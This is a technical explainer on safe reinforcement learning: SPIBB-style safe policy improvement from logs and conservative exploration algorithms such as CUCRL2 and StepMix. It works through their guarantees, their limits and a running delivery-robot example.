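An older approach, high-confidence policy improvement, tests a candidate policy before anyone uses it. It trains the candidate on one part of the log and estimates its return on the rest by importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the baseline. The user adopts the candidate only if a cautious lower estimate of its return is high enough. This method needs no model of the environment, but a run's weight is the product of the ratios for each of its actions. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of 20 recorded actions, that run gets a weight of about a million and dominates the estimate.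 The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task.

### The SPIBB algorithm

Laroche and colleagues instead restrict where the new policy may differ from the baseline. Their algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), has four steps:

1. Count how often each action $a$ was taken in each state $s$. Call this $N(s,a)$.
2. Mark the pair $(s,a)$ as uncertain if $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_\wedge$.
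3. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log.
4. Find the policy that earns the most in the estimated MDP, among all policies that give every uncertain pair exactly its baseline probability.

The last step uses policy iteration. The algorithm computes the value of each action under the current policy. In each state, it then gives all the probability not reserved for uncertain actions to the well-tested action with the highest value. It repeats both operations until the policy stops changing.

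In SPIBB, "bootstrapping" means using the baseline's action probabilities where data are scarce. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it usually means updating the estimated value of one state from the estimated value of the next. In statistics, it means resampling a dataset to see how much an estimate varies.

### Three routes and a threshold of 30

Suppose the delivery robot's baseline now chooses among three routes, and each trip counts as a single decision. The robot took the shortcut on three of the 243 logged trips and did not fall into the pit, so the log contains no sign of the 2% risk.

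| Route | Trips in log | Estimated earnings | Baseline | Obvious method | SPIBB, threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 200 | 8 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Riverside | 40 | 9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The shortcut has fewer than 30 trips, so it keeps its baseline probability of 0.02. The remaining 0.98 goes to the riverside route, which has the higher estimate of the other two. This raises estimated earnings from 8.2 to 9.02 per trip. The obvious method sends the robot down the shortcut every time, with estimated earnings of 10 per trip.

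With a threshold of 50, only the main road would count as well-tested. SPIBB would have no other well-tested option to shift probability to, so the new policy would be identical to the baseline. With a threshold of 3 or less, SPIBB would make the same mistake as the obvious method.

If the shortcut's estimate were 5 instead of 10, SPIBB would still take it on 2% of trips. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it, and this variant would drop the shortcut. The variant has no proof of safety, but it did better than SPIBB in most of their experiments.

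### What the bound promises

For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB meets the definition above with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat\rho(\pi)-\hat\rho(\pi_b)\big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return and $\hat\rho$ is the return in the estimated MDP. The square root bounds the error in the estimated probabilities for any pair with at least $N_\wedge$ visits. This error can recur at every step, so it is multiplied by the effective length of the task, $1/(1-\gamma)$. It affects the estimates for both the new policy and the baseline, which doubles it again. The last bracket is the estimated improvement, which offsets part of the possible loss.

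A bound can hold even when the policy takes actions the log barely covers, because the proof groups steps together. After a well-tested action, the agent may pass through a stretch of uncertain choices where it acts just as the baseline did. The log contains enough data to estimate where such stretches lead as a whole, even if it has too little on each rare action. This argument requires that the baseline itself produced the log.

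A higher threshold makes the guarantee stronger but leaves fewer places where the policy can change. Since $\zeta$ shrinks with the square root of $N_\wedge$, halving the margin takes four times as many visits. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to Wet Chicken, a small test problem with 25 states and 5 actions in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall. The baseline scores about 30 and the best policy 43. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 2.07 million visits to a pair before the policy may change there. (The paper prints 1,832,114, which is the value for $\delta = 0.95$ instead of 0.05.) Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would return the baseline with any log of reasonable size.

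### Experiments with much lower thresholds

In practice, researchers choose a small threshold and test how well the resulting policy performs. Laroche and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy has a return of 0.6. For each of several log sizes, they generated 100,000 logs, trained policies on them, and recorded the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

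The obvious method improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large logs. Planning for the least favourable plausible model did even worse, because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. A method that subtracts a penalty for rarely taken actions matched the best SPIBB variant on average, but had catastrophic runs with small logs. It also worked well only in a narrow range of penalty sizes. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, though its best setting corresponded to a confidence level of only 10%. SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses when the log held ten trajectories and the threshold was low.

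In randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, the obvious method safely improved on poor baselines, where SPIBB was needlessly conservative if the logs were small. Only the SPIBB methods were safe when the baseline was close to optimal.

The formal guarantee does not explain these results. With a threshold of 20 on the 25-state grid and $\delta = 0.1$, the first term of the bound on the loss is about 126, but every possible return lies between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out no possible loss. The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore rests on experiments in small simulated problems where researchers could check the outcome.

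A simulated helicopter task had continuous positions and speeds, so the agent almost never visited the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with pseudo-counts, which give partial weight to the same action in nearby states, and represented the values with a neural network. With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, an ordinary deep learning method did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline's average at any threshold of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The proof covers only finite MDPs with true counts, and pseudo-counts can be misleading where nearby states differ sharply, as at a cliff edge.

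### Softer limits, tighter bounds and unknown baselines

A hard threshold treats 29 visits and 3 visits alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with an error budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon .$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. For the delivery robot, moving probability from the main road to the shortcut uses up the budget about 2.8 times as fast as moving it to the riverside route. The robot can therefore move a small amount of probability to the shortcut or a larger amount to the riverside route.

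This version did better than SPIBB in experiments. Nadjahi and colleagues presented it as provably safe under the assumption that, roughly, the state-action pairs that follow a well-visited pair are not much more uncertain than it is. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple cases. If one state leads to $n$ others with equal probability, its visits are split $n$ ways, so the typical error is at least $\sqrt n$ times as large one step later. For discount factors above about 0.71, two successors are enough to break the assumption.

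They repair the proof by requiring that, in every state, the new policy also favour actions whose recorded returns under the baseline were at least as good on average. On Wet Chicken, the baseline scored 29.5 and the guaranteed floor was 21.5. The worst 1% of runs of the repaired method averaged 29.6 with 5,000 steps of data and 32.1 with a million. A sharper error estimate that uses the variance of the returns raised the million-step average to 35.4. The floor held in every run, so the guarantee was useful here, but a million steps is a lot of data for a problem with 25 states.

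*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the data that the original bound requires. The bound's most demanding term is $2^S$, which allows for an action that might lead to any state. The paper breaks each such action into a chain of yes-or-no outcomes, in which the action either leads to the first state or does not, and if not, either leads to the second or does not, and so on. Because each link has only two possible results, $2\,SA\,2^S$ in the formula becomes $8S^2A^2$, and the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The chain appears only in the proof, so SPIBB itself stays the same. For 100 states, 4 actions, returns of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.1 with 90% confidence, the requirement falls from about 100 million visits per pair to about 21 million. A further refinement reduces it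 again, but it stays above 10 million.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, get more out of the same log by pooling counts. If a robot crosses ice and the chance of slipping is the same on every square, each step provides information about all of them. Pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on two benchmarks. Before looking at any data, they also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by acting differently. However, pooling lets one unlucky estimate distort many decisions at once. On three benchmarks, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and further below it than with plain SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses stayed within the permitted margin, but in one benchmark that margin was about 2,895, which by the formula is wider than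 the whole range of possible returns. In another benchmark, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits reduced the losses.

SPIBB also requires the baseline's action probabilities, which a log of human decisions doesn't contain. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the log and still prove improvement over the true baseline. Using the estimates reduced performance only slightly in their experiments.

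### Hazards the guarantee leaves in place

The delivery robot's new policy takes the shortcut on 2% of trips, and each of these carries a 2% risk of ending up in the pit. The overall risk is therefore 0.04% per trip, or about 33% over a thousand trips. SPIBB has left this risk the same as it was under the baseline. The new policy also has no way out of the pit if the baseline has none.

More data can make the policy more dangerous, because the guarantee concerns expected return. If a fleet of robots shares a log of thousands of shortcut trips, the 2% risk is precisely known. If the only alternative is the original route, which earns 8, the shortcut still has the higher expected return at a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, so SPIBB would send every robot down it. The estimate would be correct and the guarantee would hold, but almost every robot would end up in the pit. A designer can prevent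 this by attaching a large enough penalty to the pit, which SPIBB does not do on its own.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that SPIBB's notion of safety assumes that the baseline is safe. They add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before SPIBB runs. The user must list the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The method computes an interval for each transition probability from the log. For each action, it uses the least favourable values in these intervals to compute the chance that the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield removes the action if the chance of failure is $\theta$ or more. The method shares any probability that the baseline gave to removed actions equally among the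 rest.

When the target is the depot, this condition resembles the ability to return, because getting stuck counts as failure. At an overall confidence of 90%, the three clean trips in the robot's log are consistent with a fall probability of up to about 85%, so the shield removes the shortcut. SPIBB then chooses the riverside route every time, and the inherited risk disappears. This is possible because someone gave the algorithm a map showing that the shortcut might lead to the pit.

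Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies trained on little data often failed to reach the goal but almost never fell into a hole. In random MDPs, where many actions carried some risk of a trap, shielded policies trained on small logs still had slightly negative returns, which means they sometimes ended in a trap.

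The shield checks only whether a safe enough continuation exists, and the policy does not have to follow that continuation. The check also does not account for risks already taken. At $\theta = 0.05$, the shield would allow the shortcut after about 2,400 shortcut trips with falls at the expected rate. It would then allow the shortcut on every trip, so the risk would build up as it does under repeated δ-safe plans. In states where no action passes the test, the method permits the least dangerous actions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

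### Improving again and again

Running the new policy produces a new log, and the user can apply SPIBB again. The counts grow for every action the policy still takes. The delivery robot takes the shortcut about five times in every 243 trips, so after six more rounds the count reaches 30 and the shortcut becomes eligible.

By then there is a 42% chance that the robot has fallen into the pit. Otherwise the log shows 30 shortcut trips with earnings of 10 and no falls, and SPIBB moves all the probability to the shortcut. A threshold of 30 is too low to reliably reveal a 2% risk. The log needs 149 shortcut trips to have a 95% chance of containing a fall, and a single robot making that many trips has the same 95% chance of being lost. The evidence therefore has to come from a simulator or from a fleet, which can lose robots and still use the data.

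The permitted losses also accumulate. If the user compares each new policy with the one before it, the total loss over ten rounds can reach $10\zeta$, and the probability that the guarantee fails in at least one round can be as high as $10\delta$. To keep the totals at their original levels, the user must divide both $\zeta$ and $\delta$ by ten. Dividing $\delta$ by ten increases the required visits only slightly, since $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm, but dividing $\zeta$ by ten multiplies them by a hundred.

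Optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 favor untried actions, whereas SPIBB never makes an uncertain action more likely than it is under the baseline, however promising it looks. Laroche and colleagues note that their variant that drops poor-looking uncertain actions may be a bad choice when data arrive in several batches, because it can be better to keep exploring those actions. The original version keeps taking them with the same probability as the baseline.

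Neither version takes an action that the baseline never took. An action with probability zero gets no visits, and without visits its probability stays at zero. If each round uses only the latest log, the set of actions in use can shrink but never grow. For example, the robot stops using the main road after the first round, and later logs contain no data on that road, so the robot would not go back to it even if the riverside route flooded. Keeping the old log preserves the main road as an option, but the proof no longer applies directly, since the current policy did not produce all the data. If the baseline takes only one action in each state, SPIBB can never change it. Scholl and colleagues had to make their Wet Chicken baseline act at random on a tenth of its steps to get data they could learn from. Someone has to decide to add such random steps, and the guarantee does not cover any losses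 they cause.

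## Earning nearly as much as the baseline while learning

SPIBB works from a finished log and never makes an uncertain action more likely. An agent that learns on the job has to try uncertain actions, and whoever relies on its earnings will want to limit what the trials cost. Conservative exploration does this by putting a floor under the agent's total reward. At every time $t$, the expected total must be at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the baseline policy $\pi_b$ would have earned by then:

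$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\Big] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\Big] \quad\text{for all } t .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent may never be more than 10% behind the baseline. It also tries to keep its regret low within that limit, so it can't follow the baseline forever.

How strict a percentage floor is depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose a customer pays the delivery robot's owner a flat 100 per trip, even if nothing is delivered, on top of the 8 that the baseline route earns. The baseline now earns 108 per trip and the 10% floor is 97.2, so a robot that never delivers anything still meets the floor because it earns 100.

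### Building a margin in a bandit

The idea comes from multi-armed bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, known as arms, and receives a random reward. Its choice has no effect on later rounds. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants to test new page designs, but the company can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point.

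Let $\mu_0$ be the expected reward of the default arm. Each time the agent plays this arm, it earns $\mu_0$ while the floor rises by only $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, so the margin above the floor grows by $\alpha\mu_0$. The agent can use this margin to experiment. Suppose someone resets the delivery robot after every trip and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A trip by the baseline route adds 0.8 to the margin. An untried route might earn nothing while the floor rises by 7.2, so the robot needs nine baseline trips before it can risk one on the new route, or 99 if $\alpha$ is 0.01.

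Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, applies this reasoning in every round. It computes a range of plausible values for each arm's expected reward and selects the arm whose range has the highest upper end. It then adds up the lowest plausible rewards of its past choices and the newly selected arm. If the sum is above the floor, it plays the selected arm, and otherwise it plays the default. As the ranges narrow, the provable margin grows and the algorithm plays the default less often.

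For $K$ alternative arms and $n$ rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the floor holds in every round and the regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm and the second is the price of the floor. A cruder method plays only the default arm until the margin covers the worst regret that learning could cause. This multiplies the regret bound by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, a factor of 20 if $\mu_0 = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. Some price is unavoidable: any algorithm that respects the floor, even if only in the last round, has an expected regret of at least about $K/(51\,\alpha\mu_0)$ in some bandit problem.

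### When the baseline stops paying

Saving up reward before exploring works in a bandit because a failed experiment loses at most one round's reward, and the default arm then earns as much as before. In an MDP, an experiment can leave the agent in a state where the baseline policy earns less.

If nobody resets the delivery robot, it can make nine baseline trips, take the shortcut on the tenth, and fall into the pit. Its total stays at 72, exactly the floor for ten trips. On the eleventh trip the floor rises to 79.2. The robot can go back to the baseline policy, but that policy earns nothing in a pit, so the total stays below the floor.

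Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that moving from bandits to MDPs is difficult mainly because an action can give a high immediate reward but lead to a region where the agent can no longer meet the floor. Even without such a region, running the baseline may not immediately build a margin above the floor, because the agent may be in a state that the baseline would never have reached. They therefore considered four conditions, which differ in what the agent compares with the baseline.

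### Four versions of the floor

A condition that compares gains would not account for how long a policy takes to start earning. The gain $g^\pi$ of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, and the condition would require the gains of the policies the agent has run to average at least $(1-\alpha)g^{\pi_b}$. If a robot spends its first 50 trips clearing a road, earning nothing, and then earns 10 per trip forever, its policy has a gain of 10 and meets the condition even during those 50 trips. An agent that keeps switching between such policies might meet the condition without ever earning anything.

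A stricter condition would compare the rewards the agent actually receives with those the baseline would have received. No algorithm can guarantee meeting it in general, since even the optimal policy sometimes has bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow like $\sqrt t$, which would loosen the condition over time. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) guarantees a lower bound on realised rewards, but it assumes a default arm with a known, constant reward. In an MDP, the baseline's reward depends on the state, and the agent's experiments change the state.

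Taking the expectation over all possible runs removes the effect of luck and gives the condition at the start of this section. But the agent cannot check this condition, because it sees only one run, and the expectation covers all the policies the algorithm would have chosen after different observations. The agent could simulate its own learning process in an estimated model, but if the model's error per step is $\epsilon_t$, the error in the total is about $t\epsilon_t$. Garcelon and colleagues point out that this total error grows with $t$, because the estimates of a low-regret algorithm cannot improve as fast as $1/t$.

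They settled on a conditional expectation. Let $\mu_t = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$ be the sequence of policies that the agent has actually run. The condition asks what the agent would earn on average if it ran this same sequence again from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1=s,\ \mu_t\Big] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1=s,\ \pi_b\Big].$$

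The sequence depends on what the agent observes, so the condition has to hold with high probability over possible sequences. It counts slow starts, does not penalize bad luck, and can be checked with the agent's own data, but it gives little information about where the agent is now. A robot at the bottom of the pit can still satisfy the condition, because in most reruns of the same policies it would not have fallen.

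### The CUCRL2 algorithm

Garcelon and colleagues build this condition into UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Auer and colleagues, and call the result CUCRL2. It works in phases and keeps the same policy throughout each one. (Garcelon and colleagues call the phases episodes, although nothing resets the agent between them.) Each phase has four steps:

1. Find the optimistic policy as UCRL2 does, using all the data so far, including data from the baseline.
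2. Evaluate that policy in the least favourable plausible MDP.
3. Test whether the floor would hold even then, if the phase lasted as long as it possibly could.
4. Run the optimistic policy if it passes the test, and the baseline if it fails.

The phase ends by the same doubling rule as in UCRL2, or when it is one step longer than the previous phase. The second rule is there because the test requires a limit, known in advance, on how long a bad policy could run.

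The gain doesn't reflect slow starts, so the test makes an allowance for them. The bias $h^\pi(s)$ is the difference between the total reward the agent expects when it starts policy $\pi$ in state $s$ and the total it would get by collecting the gain at every step. The span $sp(h^\pi)$ is the difference between the highest and lowest bias across starting states. Over $t$ steps, a policy's expected total reward is between $t\,g^\pi - sp(h^\pi)$ and $t\,g^\pi + sp(h^\pi)$.

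Let $T_j$ be the length of phase $j$, and let $g_j^-$ and $h_j^-$ be the pessimistic gain and bias of the policy in that phase. For phases on the baseline, the algorithm uses the baseline's true gain $g_b$ and bias $h_b$, which it assumes the user knows from past operation. Leaving out small numerical tolerances, the optimistic policy for phase $k$ passes if

$$\sum_{j<k} T_j\big(g_j^- - (1-\alpha)g_b\big) + (T_{k-1}+1)\min\big(0,\; g_k^- - (1-\alpha)g_b\big) - \sum_{j\le k} sp(h_j^-) - sp(h_b) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

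The first sum is the margin from earlier phases. The next term is the most that the new policy could take from it. The remaining terms allow for slow starts. (The formula in the paper omits the factor $1-\alpha$ for earlier phases and the span of the new policy, but the derivation needs both. Without the factor, running the baseline would never build a margin.)

Allowances for slow starts make the test harder to pass. In the inventory problem described below, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each baseline step adds 0.0565 to the margin, so it takes about 12 of these steps to cover the allowance for a single baseline phase.

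### The price in regret

With high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the conditional floor at every step, and its regret after $T$ steps is at most a constant times

$$DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)} + DS^2A\log(T/\delta) + (g^* - g_b)\,N_b + sp(h_b)\sqrt{SAT\log(T/\delta)} .$$

Here $g^*$ is the optimal gain and $N_b$ is the number of steps on which the agent runs the baseline. For long runs, the bound on $N_b$ is on the order of $\sqrt T/(\alpha g_b)$, times factors that depend on the MDP's size and travel times. Total regret therefore grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does for UCRL2 without a floor.

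In a bandit the agent needs the baseline far less. Garcelon and colleagues describe the number of baseline plays as constant, though the bound that Wu and colleagues prove includes the slowly growing factor $L$. The difference comes from changes of policy, because the agent may start slowly after each one and the number of phases can grow like $\sqrt T$. If the run is four times as long, the bound on baseline steps doubles. For tasks that reset after every episode, Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically, since every policy starts from a fresh state.

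The factors in the bound on $N_b$ include the worst-case diameter,

$$\Upsilon = \max_{s\ne s'}\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\,[T(s' \mid \pi, s)],$$

which is the expected travel time between two states under the slowest policy. The ordinary diameter $D$ uses the fastest policy instead. CUCRL2 needs $\Upsilon$ because of its pessimistic evaluations. In a favourable model, the agent can leave a bad state quickly, so the spans of optimistic values stay below about $D$. A fixed policy in an unfavourable model may take much longer to leave. $\Upsilon$ is finite only if the MDP is ergodic under every policy, whereas UCRL2 needs only a communicating MDP. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets really requires the stronger assumption.

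### Inventory, maintenance and a small grid

The main experiment is a stock-keeping problem. At the start of each month, a manager with room for six items decides how many to order to meet random demand. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, storage costs 1 per item, and each sale brings in 8. The baseline restocks to four items whenever fewer remain. With the rewards rescaled, the optimal gain is 0.603 and the baseline's is 0.565, so running the baseline for all 70,000 steps would give a regret of about 2,660.

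Across 100 runs, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, which happened sooner when $\alpha$ was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never fell below the floor at any tested level of $\alpha$. UCRL2 learned faster but often fell below it, especially when $\alpha$ was small. To get a better estimate of the margin, Garcelon and colleagues recalculated the value of all past policies in every phase, a change that their regret proof does not cover.

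The inventory problem also violates the theorem's assumption. If the manager never orders anything, the warehouse eventually empties and stays empty. Under the baseline, once stock falls below five items, it never returns to five or six. Some policies therefore never reach some states, so $\Upsilon$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The algorithm still works because mistakes in this problem are temporary. Customers buy surplus stock, and the manager can order more when the shelves are empty.

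A maintenance problem with 121 states gave a similar result. The optimal gain was 0.89, the baseline's was 0.82, and $\alpha$ was 0.001. UCRL2 violated the floor 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures, while CUCRL2 never violated it. On a 3 by 4 grid with a pit and a reset every ten steps, an ordinary optimistic algorithm was below a 5% floor for 83% of the first 300 episodes.

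### A floor for every episode

A floor under the cumulative total lets good episodes pay for bad ones. That may suit a company's revenue, but not a hospital where each episode is a different patient. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the policy in every episode $k$ to have an expected return $V^{\pi_k}$ above a fixed level $\gamma$:

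$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi_k} \ge \gamma \ \text{ for all } k\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The agent can no longer use earlier good episodes to make up for a poor one, so it needs policies that explore a little and are still good enough. For episodes of $H$ steps, the StepMix algorithm constructs $H+1$ candidates, each of which follows the baseline for some number of initial steps and an optimistic policy afterwards. It computes a pessimistic value for each candidate. Among those with a value of at least $\gamma$, it picks the one with the fewest baseline steps and mixes it with the candidate that has one fewer baseline step.

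Suppose episodes last three steps and $\gamma = 2.2$. The candidate that follows the baseline for two steps has a pessimistic value of 2.4, and the one that follows it for one step has a value of 1.9. These two policies differ only at step 2. StepMix follows the baseline at step 1 and the optimistic policy at step 3. At step 2 it picks the optimistic policy with probability

$$\frac{2.4-2.2}{2.4-1.9} = 0.4,$$

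which makes the pessimistic value of the mixture exactly 2.2. If no candidate reaches $\gamma$, the agent runs the baseline for the whole episode.

Let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the optimal policy and the baseline, and let $\kappa$ be the gap between the baseline and the floor. Over $N$ episodes, StepMix has the regret of an unconstrained algorithm, of order $\sqrt{H^3SAN}$, plus extra regret from the floor of order $H^3SA\,\Delta_0(1/\kappa^2 + S/\kappa)$, which grows with $N$ only through logarithmic factors. For the easier cumulative floor, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that the extra regret is at least of order $H^3SA\,\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. Even without the $S/\kappa$ term, StepMix's extra regret is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, although Li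 and colleagues describe the two as equal up to a constant. The factor is 5 for $\Delta_0 = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, and it grows as the user tightens the floor.

A simpler variant, EpsMix, draws at random at the start of each episode whether to run the optimistic policy or the baseline throughout. Before the draw, the expected return meets the floor, and the proven regret is of the same order. After the draw, though, some episodes run a policy whose expected return is below the floor, so a patient who accepted the draw might still object to the treatment it selected.

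In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, both algorithms learned the optimal policy without falling below the floor, and EpsMix was slightly faster. Li and colleagues also replaced the given baseline with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 logged episodes of an unknown but acceptable policy, which had little effect on performance. Their theorem requires a number of logged episodes that grows like $1/\kappa^2$, so the log must be large if the logged policy barely met the floor.

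### Limiting the harm within an episode

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and forbid the agent from making up for a bad decision later in the same episode. At each step they measure how much the agent loses in expectation by taking its chosen action $a_\tau$ and then returning to the baseline, compared with following the baseline throughout. The sum of these losses, the reward deficit, must stay within a budget $\eta$:

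$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \max\big(V_\tau^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau) - Q_\tau^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\; 0\big) \le \eta \quad\text{for every step } t .$$

$V_\tau^{\bar\pi}$ is the value of following the baseline $\bar\pi$ from step $\tau$, and $Q_\tau^{\bar\pi}$ is the value of taking the action first and then following the baseline. The maximum with zero prevents gains from cancelling losses. After each episode, the algorithm recomputes the baseline pessimistically from all the data so far. For example, once a hospital's records show that a treatment works well, the algorithm has to give each new patient that treatment or something only slightly worse.

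Xu and colleagues spread one exploratory episode over several real ones. When the agent has used half the budget, it records its current state and switches to the baseline. In the next episode it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, and then resumes exploring. Once the exploratory parts add up to a full episode, the algorithm treats them as one and updates its exploration policy. If the agent instead explored from the start of every episode and switched to the baseline when the budget ran low, it would learn nothing about the states it reaches late. The regret still grows like the square root of the number of episodes, with a factor of $1/\eta$ for the interruptions.

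The proof requires that a single action never loses more than $\eta/2$, whatever the policy. This explains the switch at half the budget, but it also rules out any action that is catastrophic by itself. The proof also assumes that every policy reaches every state within $H/2$ steps on average, so each episode, under any policy, has at least an even chance of visiting any given state, including the worst one. Medicine doesn't satisfy this assumption because no treatment returns a dead patient to an earlier state.

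Xu and colleagues nevertheless tested the method on two simulated medical tasks. In the first, the agent chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a simulation based on hospital records. Its regret levelled off about as quickly as that of an unconstrained algorithm and of the episodic algorithm by Garcelon and colleagues. The new method usually stayed within the deficit budget. The other two exceeded it much more often, because a cumulative floor does not protect individual patients.

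The second task was a simulated HIV treatment with continuous measurements of the patient's condition. The agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it resumed exploring when it came close to the recorded state.

| Method | Best discounted return (millions) |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Xu and colleagues, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Xu and colleagues, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
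| Pessimistic learning without exploration | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The method exceeded the budget far less often than ordinary Q-learning and earned about as much. The returns are weaker evidence that exploring is worthwhile, because with a budget of 60 the method did slightly worse than pessimistic learning alone, and a larger budget did not consistently help.

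### Neural networks and recent variants

CUCRL2 and StepMix count visits to individual states, so they cannot handle problems with continuous states. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) replace the model of the environment with importance sampling of earlier runs. They prove a regret bound for this version, but the error margins are very wide in practice. In a task where a car must climb a hill, they had to cap the margin at 20, which is still more than the baseline's return of 17.

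Daoudi and colleagues propose a general scheme for larger problems. Any deep learning agent can suggest a policy, and a separate procedure estimates the policy's return from several different subsets of stored data. The procedure uses the disagreement among these estimates to calculate a pessimistic value. If the total is below the floor, the agent runs the baseline. In three runs on each of two simulated walking and running tasks, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the agent was safe "most of the time". Neural networks tend to overestimate returns, even when the estimates are meant to be pessimistic, so the researchers had to enforce a tighter floor internally than the one they wanted to meet.

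Two 2026 papers change the limit on how far the agent may fall below the baseline. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every choice to have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's, so high rewards in earlier rounds cannot make up for a bad one. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage with a limit on the expected total loss relative to the baseline, which may grow only logarithmically. It requires a baseline that occasionally tries every arm, so the agent also learns while running the baseline.

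*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the floor to systems that show a user two items and observe which one the user prefers. In its experiments, one constrained algorithm never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's total, and its regret was 1.39 times that of its unconstrained counterpart. Always showing the baseline item gave 3.5 times the regret of the constrained algorithm. Only the better of the two items counts in each round, so the floor doesn't limit how bad the other can be.

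For MDPs, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a random draw, much like EpsMix's, to decide whether an episode runs the baseline or an exploratory policy. The probability of exploring never falls below a fixed positive level, so each selected policy is eventually run.

### The delivery robot and the floor

With a reset after every trip, the shortcut earns 9.8 on average, which is above the floor of 7.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$. It meets the floor on every trip, whether the floor applies to the running total or to each trip separately. Its reward deficit is zero because it earns more than the baseline. Yet over 50 trips the robot has a 64% chance of falling at least once. The shortcut would still meet the floor if each trip carried a 28% risk of a fall.

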